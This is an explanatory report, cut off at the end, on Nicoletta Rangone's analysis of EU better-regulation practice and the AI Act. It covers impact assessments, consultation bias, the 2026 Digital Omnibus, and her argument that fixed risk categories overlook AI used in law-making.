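# Nicoletta Rangone on AI regulation and better-regulation principles

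## Rangone, better regulation and the AI Act

Nicoletta Rangone is an Italian professor of administrative law who studies what evidence governments collect before making a rule, whom they consult, how they apply the rule and whether they later check that it worked. The European Union calls this field better regulation. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, practises it under its own guidelines, and Rangone has taught it for about a decade. In her recent writing, she asks the same questions about the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026.

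### Career and posts

Rangone is a full professor at LUMSA University in Rome. She worked for the Italian Competition Authority before her academic career, and has also worked on regulatory reform for the OECD, the World Bank and several Italian ministries and regulators, according to *Chair holder*, her LUMSA biography. EMLE, a European master's programme in law and economics on which she teaches, adds that she is a qualified lawyer and a former associate professor at the Politecnico di Milano.

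Many biographical notes still introduce her as Jean Monnet Professor of better regulation, which is out of date. Jean Monnet grants are fixed-term EU funding for teaching and research on European integration. Hers paid for a teaching module from 2016 to 2019 and a chair in the EU approach to better regulation from 2019 to 2022. She now directs a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence at LUMSA called SUSTAIN-AI-REG (Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for Regulation). The Centre studies how AI can help regulators and enforcement authorities in their own work, and what this means for the rule of law. The programme of the Centre's September 2026 summer school, LUMSA University's *European regulation for the transitions* (2026), lists Rangone as the teacher of the introduction to better regulation and as one of two teachers of a session on the state of AI regulation.

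LUMSA University also announced, in *Prof. Nicoletta Rangone, expert for the Italian Impact Assessment Scrutiny Board* (2023), her appointment to NUVIR, a unit in the Italian prime minister's office that checks the quality of the government's impact assessments. An impact assessment defines a problem, compares options and estimates their effects before a proposal is made. NUVIR's five members serve four-year terms, so an appointment made in 2023 should run into 2027.

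NUVIR examined 178 new impact assessments in 2024, according to the Italian government's annual report to parliament, the Camera dei deputati's *Relazione sullo stato di applicazione dell’analisi di impatto della regolamentazione* (2025). Of these, 73 concerned decree-laws, which are emergency measures that take effect at once. Most of those 73 reached NUVIR only after ministers had approved the decree. Since the end of 2024, NUVIR has refused to assess late analyses because they can hardly inform a decision that has already been made.

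### The better-regulation cycle

The EU version of this system covers a law from the first idea to the evaluation of its results. The European Commission begins with a call for evidence, a short document on the planned initiative that anyone may comment on for four weeks. For a legislative act, it then holds a public consultation, which normally lasts twelve weeks. It may also consult particular groups directly.

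The Commission department in charge uses what it has learned to write the impact assessment. It has to ask whether the EU needs to act, then set out the alternatives and their economic, social and environmental effects. In principle, all this happens before the Commission settles on a text. Under one maxim in the toolbox that accompanies the guidelines, evidence should inform political decisions, not the other way round.

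A draft impact assessment then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's counterpart to NUVIR. The European Commission's *General principles of ‘better regulation’* (2023), the toolbox's opening chapter, describes the Board's membership and procedure. The Board has nine full-time members, five from inside the Commission (including the chair) and four from outside, who serve nonrenewable three-year terms. The department submits its draft at least four weeks before the Board meets and must allow time to revise and perhaps resubmit it. The Board judges the quality of the analysis, not the initiative's political merits, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the reform plan of April 2026, keeps this scale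 for major proposals.

Next the Commission adopts its proposal and sends it to the two co-legislators, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The public can then comment again, and the Commission passes the comments on to both. Parliament and the Council amend the text, often heavily, and agree on a final version.

In the application stage, an EU regulation such as the AI Act binds people and companies directly in every member state, without a national law to transpose it, though national authorities still do much of the enforcement. Some years later, the Commission carries out an evaluation, or ex post review, of whether the law has been effective and efficient, is still relevant, fits with other laws, and has added anything to what member states could do alone. Under the "evaluate first" principle, the Commission should do this before it proposes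 to revise the law, so that the revision can draw on the evaluation's evidence.

### Which steps are compulsory

Much less of this sequence is legally binding than it appears. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) state that they are internal instructions to staff and that even their mandatory parts create no legal commitment towards outsiders. A company or charity that was denied the twelve weeks of public consultation therefore cannot enforce them as a promise. The toolbox is even less binding, since many of its tools are only advice.

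Commission staff must follow the guidelines, but a department can ask to skip the prior evaluation, the public consultation or even the impact assessment if it has a good reason, such as political urgency or the need for confidentiality. It needs advance approval from the vice-president responsible for better regulation if it asks when the Commission first validates a politically sensitive initiative. A director in the Commission's central secretariat decides on later requests. The department must also record the exception in the memorandum that accompanies the proposal, so outsiders can at least see that it skipped a step and why it says it did.

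The co-legislators have more freedom. In the *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2016), Parliament, the Council and the Commission recognised a joint responsibility for the quality of EU legislation. But the agreement commits Parliament and the Council to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only "when they consider this to be appropriate and necessary for the legislative process". As the Commission pointed out in its 2026 reform plan, Parliament used to carry out some of these assessments but has stopped, and the Council has never done one. The Commission has an interest in complaining, since it carries the burden of assessment while the other two institutions rewrite its texts. Still, the gap is real, and it affected the AI Act. The chapter on general-purpose AI models was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the study behind that proposal could not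 have estimated what the chapter would cost or achieve.

Proportionality has a firmer legal basis because the EU treaties require it. It means that a rule must go no further than its aim needs. The treaties also require subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Both principles bind all three institutions. Better regulation is largely a method for showing, with evidence, that a law complies with them.

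### Better regulation is not deregulation

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes better regulation as a way of preparing decisions and says it is "not about regulating or deregulating". People easily mistake it for deregulation because the method includes a search for unnecessary costs. But an impact assessment may show that the EU needs a new and demanding law, and an evaluation may show that an old law is too weak. By the same standard, a government deregulates badly if it repeals duties without asking what they achieved.

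In practice the line is thinner. Under the "one in, one out" rule, the Commission offsets any new administrative burden by removing an equivalent one, usually in the same policy area. It also aims to cut existing administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. A percentage target commits the Commission to cuts before any evaluation. The defence is that both measures concern administrative burdens such as reporting, and that simplification must leave the aims of a law intact. That defence works well enough for a duplicate form, but less well for something like a duty to register an AI system, which is paperwork for the company and also a safeguard for the people on whom it uses the system.

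### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act is an example of risk-based regulation, in which obligations vary with the risk an activity poses. The Act prohibits the practices in its highest risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, among them social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, which the 2026 amendment added, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

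High-risk AI systems rank below prohibited ones, and the Act permits them under strict requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as with software in robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan.

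Systems whose main danger is that they mislead people face lighter transparency duties. Chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark their output as artificial. Most other AI systems face no specific obligations under the Act. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, because it is hard to know how such a model will be used when a company releases it.

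The rules apply in stages. The dates now in force appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins for the rules then applicable |
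| 2 December 2026 | The added prohibition; marking duties for certain generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

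The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of 2026, set the last two dates; the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical norms that set out in detail how a company can comply. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the AI standards, on quality management.

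### Judging the Act by its performance

Rangone gives her general view of the Act in *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation*, a short essay that appeared on 10 March 2026 in The Regulatory Review, an American online publication on regulation. The essay developed from a talk she gave in December 2025, and she wrote it before the Omnibus became law.

Rangone takes the aims of the Act as given: the EU wants AI that respects health, safety and fundamental rights and still leaves room for innovation. Her example is education. Parents may like personalised teaching, but few would accept a system that labels their child "slow" for years or misreads the child's emotions. The Act treats software that adapts to a pupil's results as high-risk and prohibits software that infers the pupil's feelings. Rangone concedes that this blocks some pilots that schools elsewhere have explored. She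 presents it as a limit the EU has chosen, and she writes that dignity and privacy are non-negotiable for many Europeans.

Most of the essay's first half consists of other people's objections. Some critics think the Commission regulates because it lacks the money to invest, and that Europe neglects what AI companies need most: capital, computing power, data and skilled people. Others say that strict duties discourage experiments and delay useful products, or that a slow legislature will always regulate outdated technology. Rangone takes these worries seriously without quite adopting them. On innovation, she notes "authoritative opposing views" and links to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who traces Europe's lag in technology mainly to other causes, such as shallow capital markets and a fragmented single market. Rangone does not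 take a side in this dispute.

She is more definite that the Act's size threatens legal certainty. She wrongly counts over 1,000 recitals, articles and annexes, whereas the Act as adopted has 180 recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), 113 articles and 13 annexes, or 306 in all. Her complaint may still hold, because it also concerns the guidelines, codes and technical standards that add to the text.

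Rangone ends with her own thesis, that the Act's success will depend less on the ambition of its wording than on how authorities carry it out. She concludes that AI governance will be judged "not by regulatory volume but by regulatory performance", and borrows the contrast between "law in books" and "law in action" from the American jurist Roscoe Pound.

A long law does not necessarily protect people, and shortening it does not make it work better. This should trouble both those who count the Act itself as an achievement and those who would measure simplification in pages. Rangone does not say how to measure performance. She wants enforcement that promotes innovation, safeguards rights and improves human well-being, but offers no way to weigh these goals when they conflict, as they do in her own classroom example. The Commission's evaluation criteria, which she does not invoke in the essay,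 could supply part of a measure. But applying them requires some experience of the rules in practice, and there will be none before December 2027 for high-risk systems, the part of the Act with the heaviest duties.

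## Evidence and consultation before rules are adopted

Rangone's clearest statement on evidence is in the part on impact assessment that she wrote for *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025), an article about how parliaments and regulators use AI when they write rules. She argues that an impact assessment involves value judgments as well as technical work, because the officials who carry it out have to balance advantages against disadvantages and decide how much to value things like human life or air quality. Their report does not bind the final decision-maker, but it can heavily influence them. She also calls consultation an essential phase of the assessment.

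AI tools can help with impact assessments by gathering data and counting the burdens a rule would create, but Rangone warns that "AI is not forward-looking". A tool that relies mainly on historical data may underestimate new entrants and emerging risks, or miss changes in how people behave. Human analysts using the same data can make the same mistakes, but they can also ask people what is about to change.

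### Who takes part in consultations

Under its existing minimum requirements for consultation, the Commission should consult early, make both the process and the documents accessible, and tell participants what it did with their comments. In *Improving consultation to ensure the European Union's democratic legitimacy* (European Law Journal, published online in 2022 and cited in her later work as 2024), Rangone accepts these requirements but thinks they are not enough, because officials and the public both make predictable errors of judgement.

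Officials tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe. The tendency grows once they have spent months on a draft or announced it in public, which is one of Rangone's reasons for consulting early. She cites the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's complaints about selective readings of the evidence and options that centre on a choice already made. She calls this an example "though not yet proof" of bias. Her caution is justified, since officials may also leave out options because their political superiors have told them to.

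Unlike large companies, most households do not monitor consultations. In 2015 the Commission consulted on an energy efficiency law that, among other things, entitled customers to information about their past consumption. Only 6% of the replies came from individual citizens. Unclear questions can also discourage people from replying. A 2020 consultation on digital services asked all respondents, including citizens, about the "gatekeeper role" of large online platform companies without explaining which companies counted as large.

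Rangone proposes separate questionnaires for experts and lay people, seminars for individuals, simplified forms for small firms, and short, plain documents that link to the full text. But she does not want as many comments as possible, because officials who receive too many may concentrate on answering them and miss the useful information. She therefore wants authorities to explain at the start what participants can still change.

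The timing of consultation involves a similar trade-off. Stern, in *A European Perspective on Regulation*, reports a panel at which Rangone discussed consulting twice, once early and once on a draft. Officials are more open to persuasion early on, but an early round can also tire people out, and Rangone thought the later round important with or without it. Christiane Arndt-Bascle of the OECD, also on the panel, doubted that regulators could manage two rounds for every rule.

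Nobody has yet shown that most of these remedies work in EU consultations. Rangone acknowledges this and calls for experiments, but only where a bias is common and serious enough to justify the time and cost. Until someone runs those experiments, her article is more useful for identifying flaws in a consultation than for designing a good one.

### The AI Act's impact assessment

The Commission did carry out an impact assessment for its 2021 proposal. As the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out, it compared five options:

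- a voluntary labelling scheme
- separate rules for particular sectors
- binding requirements for high-risk AI systems
- the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- binding requirements for all AI systems

The Commission preferred the fourth option. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting binding requirements to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree. The Commission estimated total compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Checking compliance could add another 2–5%. For these estimates, the Commission assumed that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

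The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. This held up the proposal, because the European Commission needs a positive opinion, with or without reservations, before it can adopt an initiative that has an impact assessment. The Board found that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content. It asked the department to justify its choice of four prohibited practices and its lists of high-risk systems and obligations, and to show what alternatives it had considered. It also wanted a fairer account of what different groups, including small firms and relevant minorities, had said in the consultation. Rangone had collected very similar complaints from the Board's opinions on other laws.

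The department resubmitted its report in February 2021, and the Board approved it with one remaining criticism. The report still did not justify its cost figures or give their sources, so the Board found it hard to judge whether fixed costs would keep small firms and new entrants out of the market.

According to a table attached to the opinion, the department expected a company to pay €6,000–7,000 per application to meet the requirements initially and €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance, apart from recurring costs. It gave no figures for the benefits, describing fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable" and greater trust as not directly quantifiable. It therefore could not subtract the costs from the benefits, and the Commission had to decide that the protection was worth the cost. This is the kind of value judgement Rangone describes. It is legitimate, but the Commission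 should present it as a judgement and not as the result of a calculation.

The calculation omitted a large cost. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank behind the Commission's supporting study, had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used these estimates to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product.

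CEPS replied that a company bears the full cost only if it has no quality management system already, and that later products cost less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff similarly argued that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". That is reasonable for an estimate of the average company's costs, but it does not answer the Board's question about new entrants, which are the companies least likely to have such a system.

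### Did anyone assess the general-purpose model rules?

None of the five options concerned general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the Council settled the rules for these models in December 2023, during the first 22 hours of a negotiating session, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Parliament's approach appears to have prevailed. The rules require developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

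Given its record, the Council almost certainly made no impact assessment of these rules, and Parliament is not publicly known to have made one. Most likely, no institution formally estimated the chapter's costs and benefits before adoption. Reliable figures would have been hard to produce because ChatGPT had been on the market for only about a year. But an assessment could at least have compared binding rules with the codes of conduct that three governments wanted, which would have been useful even without precise costs.

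Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, applies better-regulation principles to the whole Act in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). He finds much of it proportionate, because most AI applications face few obligations and the stricter duties often leave companies room to decide how to comply. Providers of high-risk systems, for example, have to reduce risks only to an acceptable level. But he finds the categories crude, because all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, however useful it is.

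Meyers is more critical of the chapter on general-purpose AI models. He thinks legislators assumed that one company makes a model, others build applications on it, and the first company can answer for the model. Developers now also train models on the output of other models, so they may be unable to give the assurances the Act requires. Legislators might not have foreseen this even with an impact assessment, but they would have had to state their assumptions.

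Meyers also criticises the preparation of the code of practice, a voluntary document that shows model providers how to comply with the chapter. As he reads the Act, the providers and national regulators should have done most of the drafting, but the Commission gave civil society a significant say. In an earlier article for the Centre for European Reform, *Implementing the AI Act*, he wrote that the process had nearly a thousand participants and about nine months to finish. He doubted that anyone could properly assess so many views in that time.

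Rangone's work on consultation supports both sides. She wants authorities to reach people who would otherwise not take part, but she also warns that too many comments can bury the useful ones. Meyers is right about the timetable. His preference for letting providers do the drafting is harder to accept, because it depends on companies looking for the most efficient way to meet the law's aims. Providers know the most about their models, but they also have an interest in weak requirements.

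### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of its seventh package of simplification measures. It wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, drop a registration duty and let more companies use sensitive personal data to correct bias.

Accounts differ on when the amendment became law, partly because some writers use the date of Parliament's vote. The Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision of 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, when it was signed. The journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes.

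Rangone's objections, in her essay for The Regulatory Review, concern the proposal, and Parliament and the Council met some of them.

Rangone objected to the Commission's proposal to remove the duty to register AI systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Such a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules even if it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, but the 2024 Act still required its provider to register it. She argued that even a preparatory task can shape a decision, as when software selects which taxpayers to investigate or makes an error about an asylum seeker's origin. Parliament and the Council restored the duty, so her objection no longer applies to the law in force.

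A company that wants to know whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally protects strictly. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed loosening that test and extending the permission to other AI systems. Under the agreement reported in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the permission extends to other AI systems, but companies may still use the data only "where strictly necessary" and with safeguards.

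Rangone feared that the Omnibus would replace an opt-in system with an opt-out one and let companies avoid data protection rules by claiming that their data were anonymous. These fears better fit a companion proposal that the Commission made the same day to amend the EU's general data protection law. Her narrower worry that more companies will handle sensitive data still applies to the Omnibus.

Rangone criticised the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without a full public consultation or an impact assessment. The Commission had invited comments in a call for evidence but did not hold the usual twelve-week consultation, and it published a staff document instead of an impact assessment. The final text could not resolve this objection, because it concerned procedure. She also found the drafting convoluted, since three articles of the proposal changed 30 articles of the AI Act and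 added two more.

The Commission argued for speed because the high-risk rules would start on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union accepted this, and Parliament said both meant to adopt the amendment before that date. In the recitals published by the Council, the legislators add that delays in setting up national authorities and compliance checks had made the burden heavier than expected, and that consultations had shown a need for further measures.

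This is a good argument for the postponement, because companies would otherwise have had to prepare for requirements that nobody had yet explained in technical detail. It is a weaker argument for the other changes, because neither the registration duty nor the rules on sensitive data had to change by August. The Commission could have put them in a separate proposal with a proper consultation. It also had some warning, since the standards bodies had missed their first deadline seven months before the proposal. That left time for twelve weeks of public consultation, even if not for a full impact assessment.

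Rangone cites the European Ombudsman in support of her criticism. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals, including its failure to properly justify departing from its own better-regulation rules. The inquiries covered legislation against migrant smuggling, changes to the common agricultural policy, and the first omnibus package, on companies' sustainability duties. The Ombudsman made no finding on the AI proposal. The decision shows that Rangone's concern about fast-track lawmaking is well founded, but it does not prove that the Commission broke its rules when preparing the AI proposal.

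Others object that the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. A year earlier, Meyers had written that the Act's real burden lay in its substantive demands, not in reporting. The European Parliament, by contrast, presents it as a merit that the amendment maintains the Act's main provisions. An impact assessment could have shown how much a company saves from each change and what protection people lose, though it would not have settled this dispute.

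### The April 2026 reform plan

The Commission published its reform plan a month after Rangone's essay, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. The Commission's complaint that Parliament and the Council do not assess their own amendments also applies to the Omnibus, because the two institutions added a prohibition that the Commission had not proposed. This prohibition, the Act's ninth, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

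Few people would want Parliament and the Council to delay a ban on such systems by a year for a study, and a strict duty to assess every substantial amendment would make late compromises much harder to reach. It would be more realistic to ask for a short assessment of the most important amendments. The Commission is in a weaker position to ask for this because it did not properly assess the Omnibus itself.

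## Risk categories and proportionate obligations

When the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the Commission's impact assessment, it asked for a better justification of the list of high-risk uses. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Rangone and Luca Megale, a research fellow in administrative law at LUMSA, make the more basic objection that legislators who sort AI into risk categories in advance will misjudge some uses and overlook others. Their main example of an overlooked use is AI that helps parliaments and regulators make rules.

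Rangone wrote the section on the risks of AI in law-making (II) and the final considerations (V). Megale wrote the introduction (I), the analysis of the Act (III) and the section on possible remedies (IV).

### The argument in four steps

1. Proportionate regulation fits duties to risks that someone has assessed case by case, and changes them as evidence comes in.
2. The AI Act instead fixes its risk categories in the legislation and provides no general method for assessing a particular system.
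3. The categories can therefore include harmless systems and miss harmful ones.
4. AI used to make laws and regulations can damage rights and democracy, yet the Act largely misses it.

Megale sets out the first three steps in section III. He models the first on EU data protection law, which requires organisations that handle personal data to identify the risks themselves and choose measures against them. Rangone and Megale had already made this comparison in the jointly written conclusion of *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI* (2024). Their two other examples were that very large online platforms must assess the risks of their own services and that food safety authorities plan inspections according to risk. The food example is weaker support because it concerns where authorities send inspectors, not which duties businesses have.

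The second step needs a qualification. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and manage the risks of their own products, and the Act sets criteria for changing the list of high-risk systems. The Act requires no routine risk assessment for systems that are not on the list. A national market surveillance authority has to evaluate such a system only if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. Megale argues that this procedure does not cover law-making either.

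Rangone (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence challenging core State functions* that AI could take over time-consuming work at every stage of a rule's life cycle, but could also discriminate against people and weaken democratic representation. She wanted a general framework that each regulator would adapt to its own tasks, with people involved both in designing a system and in checking its output. *Revolutionary Impact in Life-Cycle of Rules* (Rangone, 2023), a set of slides, left open whether the proposed AI Act was enough.

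By 2025 Rangone had concluded that the Act was not enough for law-making. She blames this on the lack of a "bottom-up risk-based analysis", so she shares Megale's first premise. She also accepts that the Act protects fundamental rights better than earlier law did.

### Core, quasi-core and ancillary uses

Rangone and Megale sort the uses of AI in law-making by how close they come to the decision. Rangone's part of the article gives the examples and safeguards.

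| Class | Real example | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Core: directly part of decision-making | The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT | Oversight by people with different expertise, transparency, explainability, public data sets |
| Quasi-core: on the border between deciding and supporting the people who decide | Germany's Federal Statistical Office has tested a tool that finds passages in draft laws that affect compliance costs | Transparency, public data sets |
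| Ancillary: no effect on the legislative or regulatory function | Estonia's parliament uses speech recognition to produce verbatim records of its sittings | General information to the public about each authority's uses of AI |

The Porto Alegre councillors did not know that ChatGPT had written the text, according to the 2024 chapter by Rangone and Megale. If disclosure had been required, they would have known to read it with particular care.

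The German tool learns from a database of what laws have cost since 2012 and predicts which paragraphs of a new draft will change those costs. If it misses a paragraph, the impact assessment may understate the burden. Rangone now thinks AI can do this kind of limited task well, although in her 2023 slides she rated it as not useful for measuring administrative burdens because the work was "easily performed by humans".

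The borders between the classes are not stable. In 2024 Megale classed the translation of laws as quasi-core, since a nuance in translation can change what a law means. A year later Rangone listed automatic translation as ancillary. Megale's choice seems safer for the EU, which has 24 official languages.

The scheme is also somewhat ironic, since its three categories are drawn up in advance. Rangone answers that a case-by-case assessment should determine which category a use belongs to. This makes the categories a starting point, but it leaves open who carries out the assessment.

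### A tool that groups consultation comments

Rangone puts the grouping of consultation comments in the core class because it directly affects what officials learn from a consultation and use to write the rule. The Commission already has a tool for this, DORIS+, which Rangone describes in detail in her part of the 2024 chapter with Megale. DORIS+ collects the replies and separates answers to closed questions, which it can count, from free text. It translates the free text into English, picks out key phrases and topics, and rates the sentiment as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Commission departments see the results on a dashboard.

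Grouping comments saves a great deal of time, and Rangone thinks it can keep officials from being overwhelmed by them. But she worries that poor grouping can make an opinion look like the majority view when it is not.

Suppose a transport ministry receives 100 comments on a draft rule, 40 in favour and 60 against. Fifteen of the opponents praise the rule's aim before explaining why the draft would fail. A tool that groups comments by similar wording puts those 15 with the supporters. The dashboard then shows 55 comments in favour and 45 against, wrongly suggesting that most commenters support the rule.

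The wrong total may do less harm than the loss of the 15 objections, because a consultation is not a vote. Officials may never read those objections if they are in a group labelled as support.

#### What the Act requires

If the ministry built this tool itself, none of the Act's prohibitions would cover it. Rangone agrees with this result because a general ban on AI in law-making would hold back useful innovation.

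The high-risk list does not cover the ministry's tool either. The nearest entry in Annex III, "administration of justice and democratic processes", includes only AI that assists courts and dispute resolution bodies or that is meant to influence elections and voters. The ministry therefore has no duty under the Act to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, arrange human oversight or assess its effect on fundamental rights.

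The transparency duties probably do not help, because they give people a right to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and this tool sorts comments after people have sent them. Megale finds the wording unclear and would like it read broadly enough to cover tools for drafting laws or grouping amendments, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "interacting" a long way.

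If the tool also writes summaries, the Act may require it to mark them as AI-generated. A ministry that publishes such a summary to inform the public must normally disclose how it was produced, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, which a ministry can easily arrange. Megale objects that this exemption puts too much trust in human reviewers, who tend to accept what a machine gives them.

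Megale also mentions the exemption for open-source systems, which could apply if the ministry released its tool for other authorities to reuse. But Mir (2024) points out in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* that open-source systems must still comply with the prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties, which are the core of the Act. Megale notes similar limits in a footnote. The ministry's tool avoids the heavy duties because it is not on the high-risk list. If it were, releasing it as open source would not exempt it from them.

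In their articles, Megale and Mir disagree about tools built on a powerful general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Megale thinks that a public authority using such a tool would take on the duties of the model's developer. Mir reads those duties as applying only to the developer. Mir's reading is more convincing because, under the definition that Megale quotes, a company or authority that integrates someone else's model is the provider of a system, not of a model.

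#### What Rangone's safeguards would add

Under Rangone's safeguards for core uses, lawyers and computer scientists would design and check the tool together. The ministry would disclose the tool and be able to explain how it groups comments. It would rely on public data, prefer open-source software and justify any other choice.

In the invented case, the most useful safeguard is to have a person read the original comments. An official who read 20 comments picked at random from the 55 supposed supporters would find about five from opponents. An official who read only the tool's summaries might find none, and Rangone warns that human oversight fails when people rely too much on the output. Disclosure would also help, especially if respondents could see which group their comment was put in, but Rangone notes that people who understand such a tool may learn to game it. Public training data would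 matter less, because the error comes from treating similar wording as similar opinion.

The harm in this example is hypothetical, as are most of the harms Rangone and Megale describe. They show that governments use these tools, but not that any of the tools has distorted a consultation. Evidence of that would be hard to find, since the Commission rarely explains in its consultation reports which computational methods it used.

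Rangone cites a 91-participant study for the UK's Department for Transport on using AI to analyse consultation responses. Members of the public were generally comfortable with the idea but worried that AI would misread comments or treat marginalised groups unfairly. Organisations that deal with the department cared more about the quality of the analysis than its speed.

### The classroom and the limits of case-by-case assessment

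The Act's categories work better in education, the example in Rangone's 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review. Suppose a company sells schools software that adapts exercises to a pupil's earlier results. The Act permits this software but classifies it as high-risk. If the company adds a feature that uses a camera to detect boredom from the pupil's face, the Act prohibits that feature regardless of its accuracy, except for medical or safety purposes.

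This complicates the first step of the 2025 argument. Under a pure case-by-case system, the company could argue that its camera was accurate, helpful and low-risk. The ban rules this out in advance. If dignity is not negotiable, legislators have a good reason to settle some cases before anyone measures the risk.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers raises a related objection to using risk assessment to protect rights. Companies and regulators can rank risks by size, but Ebers argues that an activity either violates a fundamental right or does not. People assessing risk also tend to consider society as a whole, so they can dismiss a severe harm to one person as acceptable. This objection applies at least as much to the case-by-case assessment that Rangone and Megale prefer as it does to the AI Act.

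Their approach is more attractive where a technology has no settled purpose. Rangone points out in the same essay for The Regulatory Review that the EU designed its risk categories before generative AI became widespread. The categories depend largely on what a system is for. A ministry official might use one general assistant to sort comments, draft a clause and translate it. These tasks belong in different classes under Rangone's scheme, but a list of products could not separate them because the same product does all three.

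The legislators responded by adding the chapter on general-purpose AI models. A system built on such a model also has to meet the rules for its own risk category. But the chapter relies on another fixed threshold, since the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ebers objects that smaller models can be just as risky, and that the threshold is based more on politics than on evidence.

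### The case for fixed categories

A company that makes software for scoring exams can check Annex III and see that its product is listed. It can then budget for compliance, and its customers know what to expect. Without a list, it would have to pay for a risk assessment and hope the regulator agreed with the result, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A list also lets authorities treat similar products alike, which is harder when each product has its own assessment.

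Under the data protection model that Megale praises, the regulated party does the case-by-case assessment. For the comment tool, that would be the ministry that wants its rule adopted. As Rangone warns in her own work on consultation, officials tend to look for confirmation, so the ministry might sincerely conclude that a tool showing 55% support was working well. Her requirement for experts from different backgrounds would help, but only if they were independent enough to disagree with the ministry.

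The Act is also less rigid than the four steps suggest. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
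- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk, which probably rules out the exemption for software that adapts to a pupil's results.

Article 6(3) adds some case-by-case judgement to the fixed list, but only to release harmless systems from the high-risk rules. It cannot bring in a harmful system that the list omits, so it answers part of the complaint that the list includes too much but does not address Rangone's main example. Another weakness is that it relies on self-assessment. As Mir notes, Parliament wanted an authority to approve each exemption, but the final Act leaves the decision to the provider, who must document it.

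The same article would create a problem if legislators simply added law-making to Annex III. A ministry could then argue that grouping comments was only a preparatory task, and as the provider of its own tool, it would decide whether that was true.

### Ebers on including too much

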